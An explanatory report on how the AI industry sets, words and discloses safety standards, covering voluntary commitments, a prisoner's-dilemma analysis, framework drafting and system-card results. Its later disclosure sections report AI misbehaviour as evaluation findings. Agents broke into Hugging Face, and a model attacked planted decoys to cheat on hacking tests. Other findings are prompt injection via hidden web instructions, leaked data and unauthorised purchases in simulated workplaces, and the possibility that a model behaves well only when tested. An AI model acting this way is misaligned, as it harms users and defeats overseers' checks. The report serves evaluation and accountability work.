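# High safety and transparency standards in the AI industry, and how regulators enforce them consistently

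## What a high standard is, and why competition makes it hard to keep

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Each law on the subject sets its own definition. Since 2023 these companies have promised governments that they will test their models for severe dangers, report the results and protect the models from theft. Most of these promises were voluntary at first, but some legislatures have since written parts of them into law. Several of the companies have asked for such laws, arguing that their rivals should face the same duties. How a regulator can hold every company to one high standard depends on what the word "standard" covers and why a company might drop a standard it adopted in good faith.

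### Basic terms

A company sets out its standard in a safety framework, a published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Frameworks commonly require the company to strengthen its safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous ability, known as a capability threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, found that 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025 and that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary.

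A developer publishes a system card with a particular model to report the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some laws call a similar document a transparency report. The framework, by contrast, sets out what a company will do with any model it builds. Anthropic (2025), for example, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and also publishes system cards on its models' capabilities and limitations.

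A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required the company to make. Verification means someone other than the developer checks whether a claim is true, and enforcement means an authority imposes a consequence for a breach. Suppose a company promises to test whether each new model could help someone build a biological weapon. An outside assessor could verify the promise by rerunning the tests, and a regulator could enforce it if it had the legal power to fine the company for skipping them.

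### Voluntary undertakings from 2023 to 2026

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023 on product safety, system security and public trust. Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

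At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu AI of China.

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is not legally enforceable, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

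### High, specific, verified and binding

A high standard demands much of a company, such as expensive tests, strong security, or a delay to a profitable model. How much it demands depends partly on its scope. The July 2023 commitments applied to models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company some way behind the leaders could have signed without having to do anything for its next release. For the September round, as Wang and colleagues point out, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best one, so the same promises required more of the new signatories.

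A standard can demand a great deal without being specific. In one of the 2023 commitments, the companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams. That sounds demanding, but they set no budget, authority or head count that anyone could use to check whether they had done it. Wang and colleagues had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score any company. A standard can also be specific and demand little. If a company promised to post a one-page summary of its tests on the day of each release, anyone could check that it had, but keeping the promise would take almost no effort.

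Specific promises can also stay unverified. One of the 30 indicators is a limit on which employees can access a model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy it. A company can state this limit precisely and keep to it without outsiders being able to tell, and it may have sound security reasons for withholding the details. Wang and colleagues therefore scored what companies had documented publicly, and they accept that a company with a low score may have kept its promises without documenting that publicly.

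The 2026 accord comes closer to verification than the 2023 commitments did, but it is no more binding. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the whole process. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so two companies could each pass a different examination. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said on 3 December 2026 that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. If an auditor then finds that a safeguard does not work, the accord gives the government no power to make the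 company fix it.

The drafting shows the same weakness. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published in Homeland Security News Wire, is by a writer who had negotiated security agreements for the US committee that reviews foreign investment. The writer noted that in the central clause the signatories state what they "believe" each company "should" do, and nobody can breach a statement of belief. The word "will" appears only at the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly and work on standards. By law, the committee's own agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, and open to monitoring and enforcement, but the writer found that the accord left all of that for others to arrange.

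Making a standard law does not make it precise either. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology objected that the provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law all rest on the phrase "severe risk", which OpenAI had left undefined. The institute cited the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Four years after Congress passed that act, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that a company must report. Such a duty is legally binding, but neither companies nor the regulator can say with confidence when a company has broken it.

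### The competitive problem

A company that means to keep a demanding standard must spend money and time on it, and a rival that spends less of both can release sooner. The table below gives invented payoffs for two equally strong companies. They represent whatever the companies care about commercially, such as revenue and market position, and only their order and spacing matter.

| | Company B holds the standard | Company B lowers it |
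|---|---|---|
| **Company A holds the standard** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Company A lowers it** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If Company B holds the standard, Company A gets 3 by holding it too and 4 by lowering it. If B lowers the standard, A gets 1 by holding it and 2 by lowering it. A gets 1 more by lowering the standard in both cases, so it does not need to guess what B will do. The same is true for B, so both lower the standard and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless or dishonest, and a sincere promise by A alone to hold the standard would leave A with 1 instead of 2.

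If a regulator penalises companies for lowering their standards, each company's decision depends on the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. A fine worth 10 with a one-in-twenty chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 0.5. Lowering its standard gains a company 1 whatever its rival does, so holding becomes the better choice when the expected penalty is above 1. With an expected penalty of 1.5, a company that lowers its standard gets 2.5 if its rival holds, compared with 3 from holding, and 0.5 if its rival lowers, compared with 1 from holding.

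| Expected penalty for lowering | What the companies do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both lower | 2 each |
| 0.5 on both | Both lower | 1.5 each |
| 1.5 on both | Both hold | 3 each |
| 1.5 on A only | A holds, B lowers | A gets 1, B gets 4 |

A penalty that is too small doesn't change behaviour and only costs both companies money. The one-sided penalty does more damage. Company A obeys the rule and never pays the fine, but it finishes with 1, less than it had with no rule at all, while B collects 4. On these numbers, a company has good reason to welcome a rule that also binds its rival (3 instead of 2) and to resist the same rule if the regulator will apply it to that company alone. Unequal enforcement is therefore unfair to the company that complies, and it also fails to maintain the standard because the rival keeps lowering it.

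This small model leaves out a lot, including some pressures that favour the standard. A company that cuts its safety work may lose its reputation, and with it customers who will pay for a product they can trust. It may have to pay damages to people whom its model has harmed. It may also lose staff. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". These losses act as penalties that no regulator has to impose, and if they add up to more than 1, the company will keep the standard without any law. Whether they are that large is an empirical question. They also depend on people finding out, since customers cannot punish a cut in testing that they never hear of. Courts usually award damages only after the harm.

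Repeated competition can also help companies keep a high standard. Suppose the two companies face the same choice every year, and each will hold the standard until the other lowers it, then lower its own for good. Holding earns 3 a year, while lowering earns 4 in the first year and 2 a year after that. If a company values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's, holding is at least as good when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2. Companies with some patience can therefore keep the standard between themselves. Each must be able to see quickly whether the other has kept to it, and published test results can help with this. The arrangement also breaks down if a company thinks the next model will decide the race, because later years then matter little to it.

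The payoffs in the table include only what the companies gain and lose. If a model helped someone carry out an attack, most of the harm would fall on the public, whose losses aren't counted. Even the best outcome for the companies may therefore fall well short of what everybody else would want, so the table can be used to explain why a standard slips but not to decide how high it should be.

### Why developers ask for common rules

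Anthropic made much the same argument about competition when it endorsed SB 53, a California bill on the most powerful AI models, on 8 September 2025. It was the first large AI company to endorse the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025). The bill became law later that month. Anthropic wrote that without it, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The company said the bill would formalise what it and several rivals already did, and create a level playing field by making disclosure compulsory. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law, and wanted developers to give more detail about their tests than the bill required.

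OpenAI came to a similar position later. In 2023 it joined the White House commitments, which its *Moving AI governance forward* presented as an important step towards effective governance. In August 2025 it warned California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety (OpenAI, 2025). On 9 September 2026 the company called for mandatory national requirements and endorsed four more Californian bills. NDTV reported that it had earlier lobbied against some of them.

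Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, gave the reasons in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wrote that AI systems had begun to speed up the research that produces their successors, and that this prospect "demands more than voluntary commitments". He also objected on grounds of legitimacy that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for severe risks, and he wanted democratically accountable standards and independent verification instead. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* adds that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can reproduce. This reasoning has little to do with rivalry between companies. It would apply to a single developer with no competitors, whereas Anthropic's argument would not.

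According to NDTV, critics close to the White House suspect that the large developers have a different motive for seeking regulation, which is to secure their lead and make business more expensive for smaller rivals. This is a familiar effect of regulation, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed, and a large company can therefore gain from a rule that it also has to obey. If a programme of tests, audits and reports cost every developer $5 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion and 10% of the revenue of a company with $50 million.

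Both developers reply that small companies should be exempt. Anthropic praised SB 53 for sparing start-ups, and Lehane wanted federal duties to fall on a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories and to avoid entrenching incumbents. This is a good answer for a start-up far from the frontier, since the rule costs it nothing and burdens its largest competitors. It is a weaker answer for a company about to cross the threshold, which must take on the whole cost of compliance just as it becomes a serious rival. Raising the threshold would protect that company, but an exempt developer with a model nearly as capable as the leaders' could then lower its standard while the others hold theirs, like Company B in the last row of the second table.

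An exemption also doesn't change who writes the rules. OpenAI proposes to develop monitoring standards with other frontier laboratories, and the Institute for Security and Technology noted that under the company's federal plan, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop evaluation methods with the firms it evaluates. Those firms know the most about the models, which is a good reason to involve them, but they could settle on tests that suit their own systems and budgets. Smaller developers have already complained of being shut out. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reported on an August 2026 White House meeting about regulating frontier models, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended. Without access to the rules, a developer cannot prepare for them or judge whether they favour its larger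 rivals.

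## Writing a safety commitment that outsiders can check

A regulator can hold rival developers to the same standard only if outsiders can tell when one has broken it. That depends first on how each company words its safety framework. A sentence works as a commitment if a reader can describe something the company could do, or fail to do, that would clearly breach it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2026) examined the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers' risk management. They took their criteria from industries with longer experience of dangerous technology, such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria roughly follow the order in which a company would draft a framework, starting with the risks and ending with the people who make decisions.

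### From a named risk to a named decision-maker

METR, the research group that proposed such frameworks in 2023, compared the same twelve documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dangers they most often cover are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. A tester cannot know what to measure from a heading such as "biological weapons". Meta's 2025 framework added scenarios, including one in which small groups with low or moderate skills can consistently carry out complex laboratory work. A tester can turn that scenario into an experiment by giving novices the model and a harmless task of similar difficulty.

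A careful draft also lists the risks the company has left out and explains why, so that readers can challenge its reasoning. Cohere, for instance, excluded radiological and nuclear weapons because it considered the studies of those risks methodologically immature. Risks that nobody has identified yet are harder to plan for, and Stelling and colleagues scored no company above 10% for having a process to look for them.

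The company then sets its risk tolerance, which is how much risk it will accept. Ideally it states the severity of a harm and the highest probability of that harm it will accept over a given period. The study's example is a chance below 1% per year of economic damage above $500 million. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no acceptable probability, so a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance would both fit the text. Nobody can observe a 1% annual chance directly, so even a complete tolerance doesn't give outsiders a pass-or-fail test. It does let them ask whether the planned safeguards would plausibly keep the risk that low, and notice if the company later raises the number.

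To apply a tolerance, a company needs two kinds of measurable indicators. A key risk indicator shows how large a risk has become. For AI, this is usually a model's score on a test of a dangerous ability, but it can also be something outside the company, such as the skills of likely attackers. A key control indicator shows how well the safeguards work. One example is the share of attempts to bypass them that succeed.

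Suppose a developer gives novices a set of laboratory tasks, and 10% of the novices succeed with ordinary internet access. The developer could use their success rate with the model's help as its key risk indicator and set the threshold at 25%. Its key control indicator could be the share of expert attacks on the safeguards that succeed. If the novices' success rate reaches 25%, the framework would require the developer to keep successful attacks below 1% before it releases the model. Because tests can miss abilities that users later discover, the developer might lower the threshold to 20%.

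A commitment that sets a numerical limit should also specify how the company will test it. If 5% of attacks succeeded on average, a team that tried 20 would see none succeed about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the team would need about 299 independent attempts with no successes. If a framework gives the 1% limit but not the number or quality of the attempts, the company can pass with a few weak ones.

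Some risk indicators in existing frameworks are precise. OpenAI set one threshold for self-improving AI at several months of sustained progress in which a gain equal to the jump from its o1 model to o3 takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. Many other indicators rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". Control indicators are weaker still. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 10% for numerical limits on misuse safeguards. The rating site AI Lab Watch similarly complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance and so commit the company to little. Security against theft is easier to specify because companies can use an existing scale. Google DeepMind uses security levels from RAND, a US research organisation. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier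 Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the company's April 2026 update, its new standard for misuse risks builds on RAND's second level by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states.

In linking the two indicators, the drafter must also specify when the safeguard has to be ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development as well for one with "Critical" capability. The drafter must also decide what happens after an unclear test. A company can carry on after an ambiguous result if the rule applies only when tests show that a model has reached the threshold, but it must act if the rule applies unless tests rule this out. OpenAI took the more cautious course in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the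 company could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra.

Anthropic faced a similar problem with its threshold for automating AI research. In its public log of policy changes in February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, because it had promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That promise was a useful fallback because outsiders can judge whether one model is clearly more capable than another much more easily than whether a model can replace a researcher.

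A framework also has to say what the company will do if the safeguard is not ready. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under Anthropic's original policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic has since withdrawn that unilateral pledge. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight, but many of these are loose. xAI, for example, wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". A clause that outsiders could check would name what stops (training, a planned release, or a service already in use) and what evidence would allow it to resume.

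Finally, the framework names the people who decide and those who can overrule them. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision in most cases. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, requires approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. A draft should make clear whether each person or committee can block a decision or only comment on it.

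### What twelve companies put in writing

Stelling and colleagues scored each of 12 companies from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. They gave higher scores for firm promises than for optional ones. Anthropic came first with 34% overall, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

A hypothetical company that copied the best provision found among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap between the median and this "peer ceiling" varies across the study's four equally weighted dimensions.

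| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, advises and audits) | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identification (finding and modelling risks) | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysis and evaluation (tolerance and indicators) | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Governance has the widest gap, and Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because most companies have not adopted existing good practice. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. The low ceiling for analysis and evaluation may point to a different problem, since nobody yet knows how to set a good numerical tolerance for many AI risks. If that reading is right, a regulator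 could reasonably demand better governance now but would have to wait for or fund the research on measurement.

The 54% figure is weaker evidence that one company could keep all of these commitments at once. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score came from a company outside the five that the researchers considered leaders in capability. A developer whose models are far from any dangerous threshold can easily write an ambitious promise, because it may never have to act on the promise.

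Several of the documents have also changed since the assessment. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy (May 2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) and the framework that xAI issued in August 2025. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Meta replaced its framework on 8 April, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and Google DeepMind followed with version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. The scores for Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind therefore describe superseded texts. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called its April 2025 framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

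The scores measure what companies wrote, so a developer with excellent unpublished practices could score lower than one that writes well but does little. They are also a poor measure of a provision's quality. A company could earn credit for defining a capability threshold even if it set the threshold so high that models would cause harm before reaching it.

Scoring involved judgement too. One researcher first scored three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked the results. The line between "partially" addressing a criterion (25%) and "moderately" addressing it (50%) is not sharp, so the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third, and some of the researchers had written the risk management model that the criteria came from. They disclosed the work for G42 and published their reasoning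 for every score so that readers could challenge it. The broad finding that most companies leave a great deal unspecified does not depend on any one of these judgements.

### Wording that no conduct could breach

Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" where a firm promise would be most burdensome, including for decisions to pause. A company that writes that it "may" notify the police of a threat keeps its commitment whether or not it calls them. "As appropriate" has much the same effect, because the company decides what is appropriate and rarely has to record why.

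The frameworks in force in 2026 still contain such wording. Anthropic's risk reports will include evaluations by external parties "as appropriate". Google DeepMind commits, on its web page for *The Frontier Safety Framework*, to involving external parties "where required or appropriate". OpenAI will have outsiders test its safeguards if it thinks this is necessary and if "high quality third-party testing is available". Each condition could be sensible in a particular case, but someone who finds no evidence of outside testing cannot tell whether the company broke its promise or decided that the condition did not apply.

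A company can also promise to develop a safeguard without describing it, which leaves the content of the commitment for later. Anthropic at least labels such material in version 3.4 of its policy. It describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of planned improvements, as "not hard commitments" but public goals against which it will grade its progress. Readers then know which sentences the company considers binding, although it can still easily change the goals.

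Some clauses measure a company's risk or safeguards against those of its competitors. Suppose two developers, whose safeguards each let 1% of attacks through, reserve the right to relax them if a rival with a similar model has weaker ones. If a third developer with a similar model has promised nothing and lets 5% through, the first two may also go to 5% without breaking their commitments. To check either of them, an outsider would first have to know how capable the third developer's model is and how well its safeguards work, which that developer may keep secret.

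Anthropic defends taking rivals into account with much the same argument as the payoff table in the previous section, and adds that a careful developer that paused alone could lose its ability to do safety research. Some promises in its policy therefore depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a model able to automate AI research and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all the competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match their safety. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell which situation it is in, and outsiders will usually know less.

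Careful drafting can reduce this problem. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk that already exists. It also says that if it relies on a comparison with rivals because the industry's overall risk is high, it will publish the comparison and explain how it affected the decision. A stricter commitment could add a fixed minimum, such as the 1% limit, so that a company could strengthen its safeguards to match a rival but never relax them below that minimum. Outsiders could then check the company against one number without knowing anything about its rivals, but this would bring back the competitive disadvantage that Anthropic wants to avoid.

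### Rewriting one commitment

Take an invented promise that would not look out of place in a real framework: "We will seek external input on biological risks where appropriate." One phone call to a biologist would satisfy it, and so would no call at all if the company decided that none was appropriate. The developer with the 25% and 1% thresholds could write this instead:

> Before we release a new model or a major update, our head of safety will give an outside assessor at least 20 working days' access to the version we plan to release, with its safeguards on and off. The assessor must have no financial interest in our company. The assessor will test how much the model helps novices with our standard laboratory tasks, and will send a written report to the head of safety and the board's safety committee at least five working days before release. Unless the report shows that the model is below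 the 25% threshold, we will not release it until the assessor confirms that our safeguards meet the 1% limit. The board's safety committee can refuse any release. On the day of release we will publish the assessor's name, the dates and terms of access, the assessor's summary and our reply. We will withhold only details that could help someone build a weapon.

If access began on Monday 4 January 2027, the 20 working days would end on Friday 29 January, leaving public holidays aside. If the report were delivered on Friday 5 February, the earliest permitted release date would be Friday 12 February. Anyone could tell from the published dates that a release on 10 February was a breach, and the assessor could confirm whether the access was real. The head of safety could not claim that someone else was responsible for arranging the access.

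The timing of a review matters as much as the reviewers' access. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic gives external reviewers its risk report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. A review can therefore arrive after the company has acted, though Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing reviews before it acts. Its independence rules are stricter than the invented rules. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, the individuals involved must have no close personal relationships there, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

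A minor model update is a hard case for the new wording. Developers may adjust a released model often, perhaps to correct its formatting or to block a newly discovered attack. If every adjustment needed 20 working days of outside testing, the rule would delay repairs that make the model safer. If the company could exempt anything it called minor, it could describe its next big improvement that way. The commitment therefore needs a definition of "major update", which could cover any change that does one of the following:

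- raises the model's score on a set biology test by more than five percentage points since the last version that an outside assessor examined
- gives the model new tools or a new way of working, such as several copies cooperating on a task
- relaxes a safeguard against biological misuse.

The company must compare each update with the last version an assessor examined. If it compared each update only with the one before, ten updates that each added four points would raise the score by 40 points without triggering a review. Under the required comparison, the second update would score eight points above the assessed version, and the assessor would return. The company would run the biology test on every update and publish the score, which costs far less than a full outside assessment.

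Meta's Muse Spark Contemplating shows why the definition covers new ways of working. It uses the same foundation as Muse Spark but coordinates multiple agents while it answers, so a definition based only on the amount of extra training might have missed it. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* describes fresh tests of biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks and concludes that the variant stayed within the same risk thresholds as the original. Developers have also used other measurable triggers. Naver, a South Korean company, promised evaluations every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, and Microsoft promised to re-evaluate models at least every six months.

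Even with this wording, an assessor could be incompetent, and success on the laboratory tasks might be a poor guide to success with a real weapon. But outsiders would have the dates, names and results they need to raise these questions.

### Discretion that leaves a record

The best argument against such precise wording is that the science is immature, so a precise threshold can be wrong. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while risk assessment methods are still developing. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to replicate itself autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the company later decided that the level it had chosen did not require them. It has also revised its threshold for automated research more than once and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". For future models, Anthropic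 now considers a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk.

If a numerical threshold is too strict, staff spend time on a nonexistent danger and may neglect a real one. If it is too lax, the company can point to a passed test while the risk grows. Companies also have a legal motive to be vague, since California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

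These are good reasons to let a company change its tests and thresholds, but it should still have to explain the changes. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a framework meant for a company's own learning, and that an outside auditor can provide some accountability where public promises are loose. They object when the public also has to rely on such a flexible framework to judge whether the company is keeping its word. A framework can serve both purposes if it allows exceptions and requires the company to record and explain each one.

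In October 2024, Anthropic reported where it had fallen short of its first safety policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, which it said gave staff time to improve the tests. Some evaluations had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. The delay could be identified only because the policy set a specific deadline, which a promise to test "regularly" would not have done.

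The record had limits, however, because Anthropic reported on itself after the event and itself judged that the shortfalls posed minimal risk. Its new policy also extended the testing interval to six months because, Anthropic said, rushing tests made them worse. That may be right, but a company that relaxes a rule after missing it has an interest in finding the change justified. Someone other than the person requesting an exception should therefore decide whether to grant it.

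The developer in the invented example could add an exception for urgent repairs. If attackers were already exploiting a flaw and the repair counted as a major update, the head of safety could ask the board's safety committee to approve its release before the outside assessment. The company would publish the reason within five working days, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and describe the temporary protection it had put in place. The assessor would get the usual 20 working days, starting no later than the day of release, and the company would withdraw the update if the assessor found that it had crossed the threshold without adequate safeguards. If the company used the exception more than twice in a year, the committee would have to review the rule and publish its conclusions. Frequent exceptions could mean that the rule is badly designed or that the company is avoiding it,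 and the published reasons would help outsiders judge which.

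## Publishing the evidence: what to disclose, when and in how much detail

Outsiders can check a well-worded commitment only if the company publishes the relevant results. The hypothetical developer in the previous section promised to hold back any model that reached its 25% threshold without adequate safeguards. To check whether it kept that promise, a reader needs the novices' success rate, the version of the model they used and the date of the test. Real companies spread such facts across several kinds of documents.

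### Five documents and their uses

| Document | Question it answers | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | What will the company do if a model becomes dangerous? | Before the models it covers |
| System card | What did tests of this model show, and what safeguards does it have? | At release |
| Risk report | How much risk do the company's models pose at present, including unreleased ones? | Periodically |
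| Safety case | Why is this system safe enough for this particular use? | Before the decision it supports |
| Incident report | What went wrong, why, and what has the company changed? | After the event |

A company may have more than one framework. OpenAI already had a Preparedness Framework when, in May 2026, it published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit Californian and European requirements. OpenAI applies the newer document to models it has released and to some it uses only internally, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. Anyone checking a promise therefore has to find out which document contains it and which models it covers.

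Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to decisions about developing a model as well as deploying it.

A safety case has to connect test results to a conclusion, whereas a system card can just list them. Suppose 18% of novices complete the laboratory tasks with the model's help. To argue that the model is safe to release, the developer would also have to show that the tasks resemble real weapons work, that the testers drew out the model's full ability, and that no one could steal the model and remove its safeguards. If the testers drew out only part of the model's ability, the 18% figure is weak evidence of safety, even if the company reported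 it accurately.

A periodic risk report can take the same form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, sets out eight numbered claims about misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. One claim is that severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to exist unnoticed. Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained the current models, and its assessment of their behaviour. Each line of evidence alone supports only a judgement of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

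Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if no single problem could undermine several of them. For example, a model that recognised tests and behaved well during them could have misled Anthropic about both the earlier models and the current ones. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations. Because the claims are numbered, a critic can point to the exact step it would undermine.

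An incident report can reveal failures that the company's own tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. To judge the fix, readers need to know which safeguards were running at the time, how long staff took to notice the failures and who decided to restore access.

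### What has to accompany a test result

The same model can look safe or dangerous depending on how the company tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) contains good examples of the details a reader should look for.

Developers produce many versions of a model during training and keep changing it after release, so a card should identify the version behind each result. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at their launch. Two of its cards could therefore give different scores for what appears to be the same model, and both could be correct.

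How hard the testers tried matters just as much. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, tried to redirect Astra with malicious instructions hidden in material such as web pages. With 15 attempts per scenario, it succeeded at least once in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario were equally hard and the attempts were independent, an 8.5% chance over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% for a single attempt. A company could truthfully publish either the 15-attempt rate or the single-attempt rate, and readers who didn't know the number of attempts would draw very different conclusions from the two.

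Results also depend on whether safeguards were on. OpenAI put its models into simulated workplaces and counted harmful outcomes, such as leaked data and unauthorised purchases. It ran the test with and without a written policy telling the model when to ask for the user's approval.

| Harmful outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the approval policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy, the default for users | 8.0% | 3.0% |

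Astra's rate is less than a fifth of its predecessor's without the policy and more than a third with it. The upper row better reflects how the model itself behaves, while the lower row is closer to what users will encounter. A card should report both rates, because an attacker or a fault may remove the safeguard.

A result of zero needs particular care. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company planted decoy targets around some extremely difficult hacking exercises to see whether a model would cheat by attacking them. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that a test with two decoy services provides limited evidence about other situations. To interpret Astra's zero, readers also need to know the number of runs, as with the 1%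 limit on successful attacks in the previous section.

Finally, the document should name whoever accepted the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the Safety Advisory Group and a board committee may look at the company's decisions, but that doesn't tell a reader whether either of them examined a particular model. A line giving the decision, the date and the people who approved it would show this.

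### Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra compared

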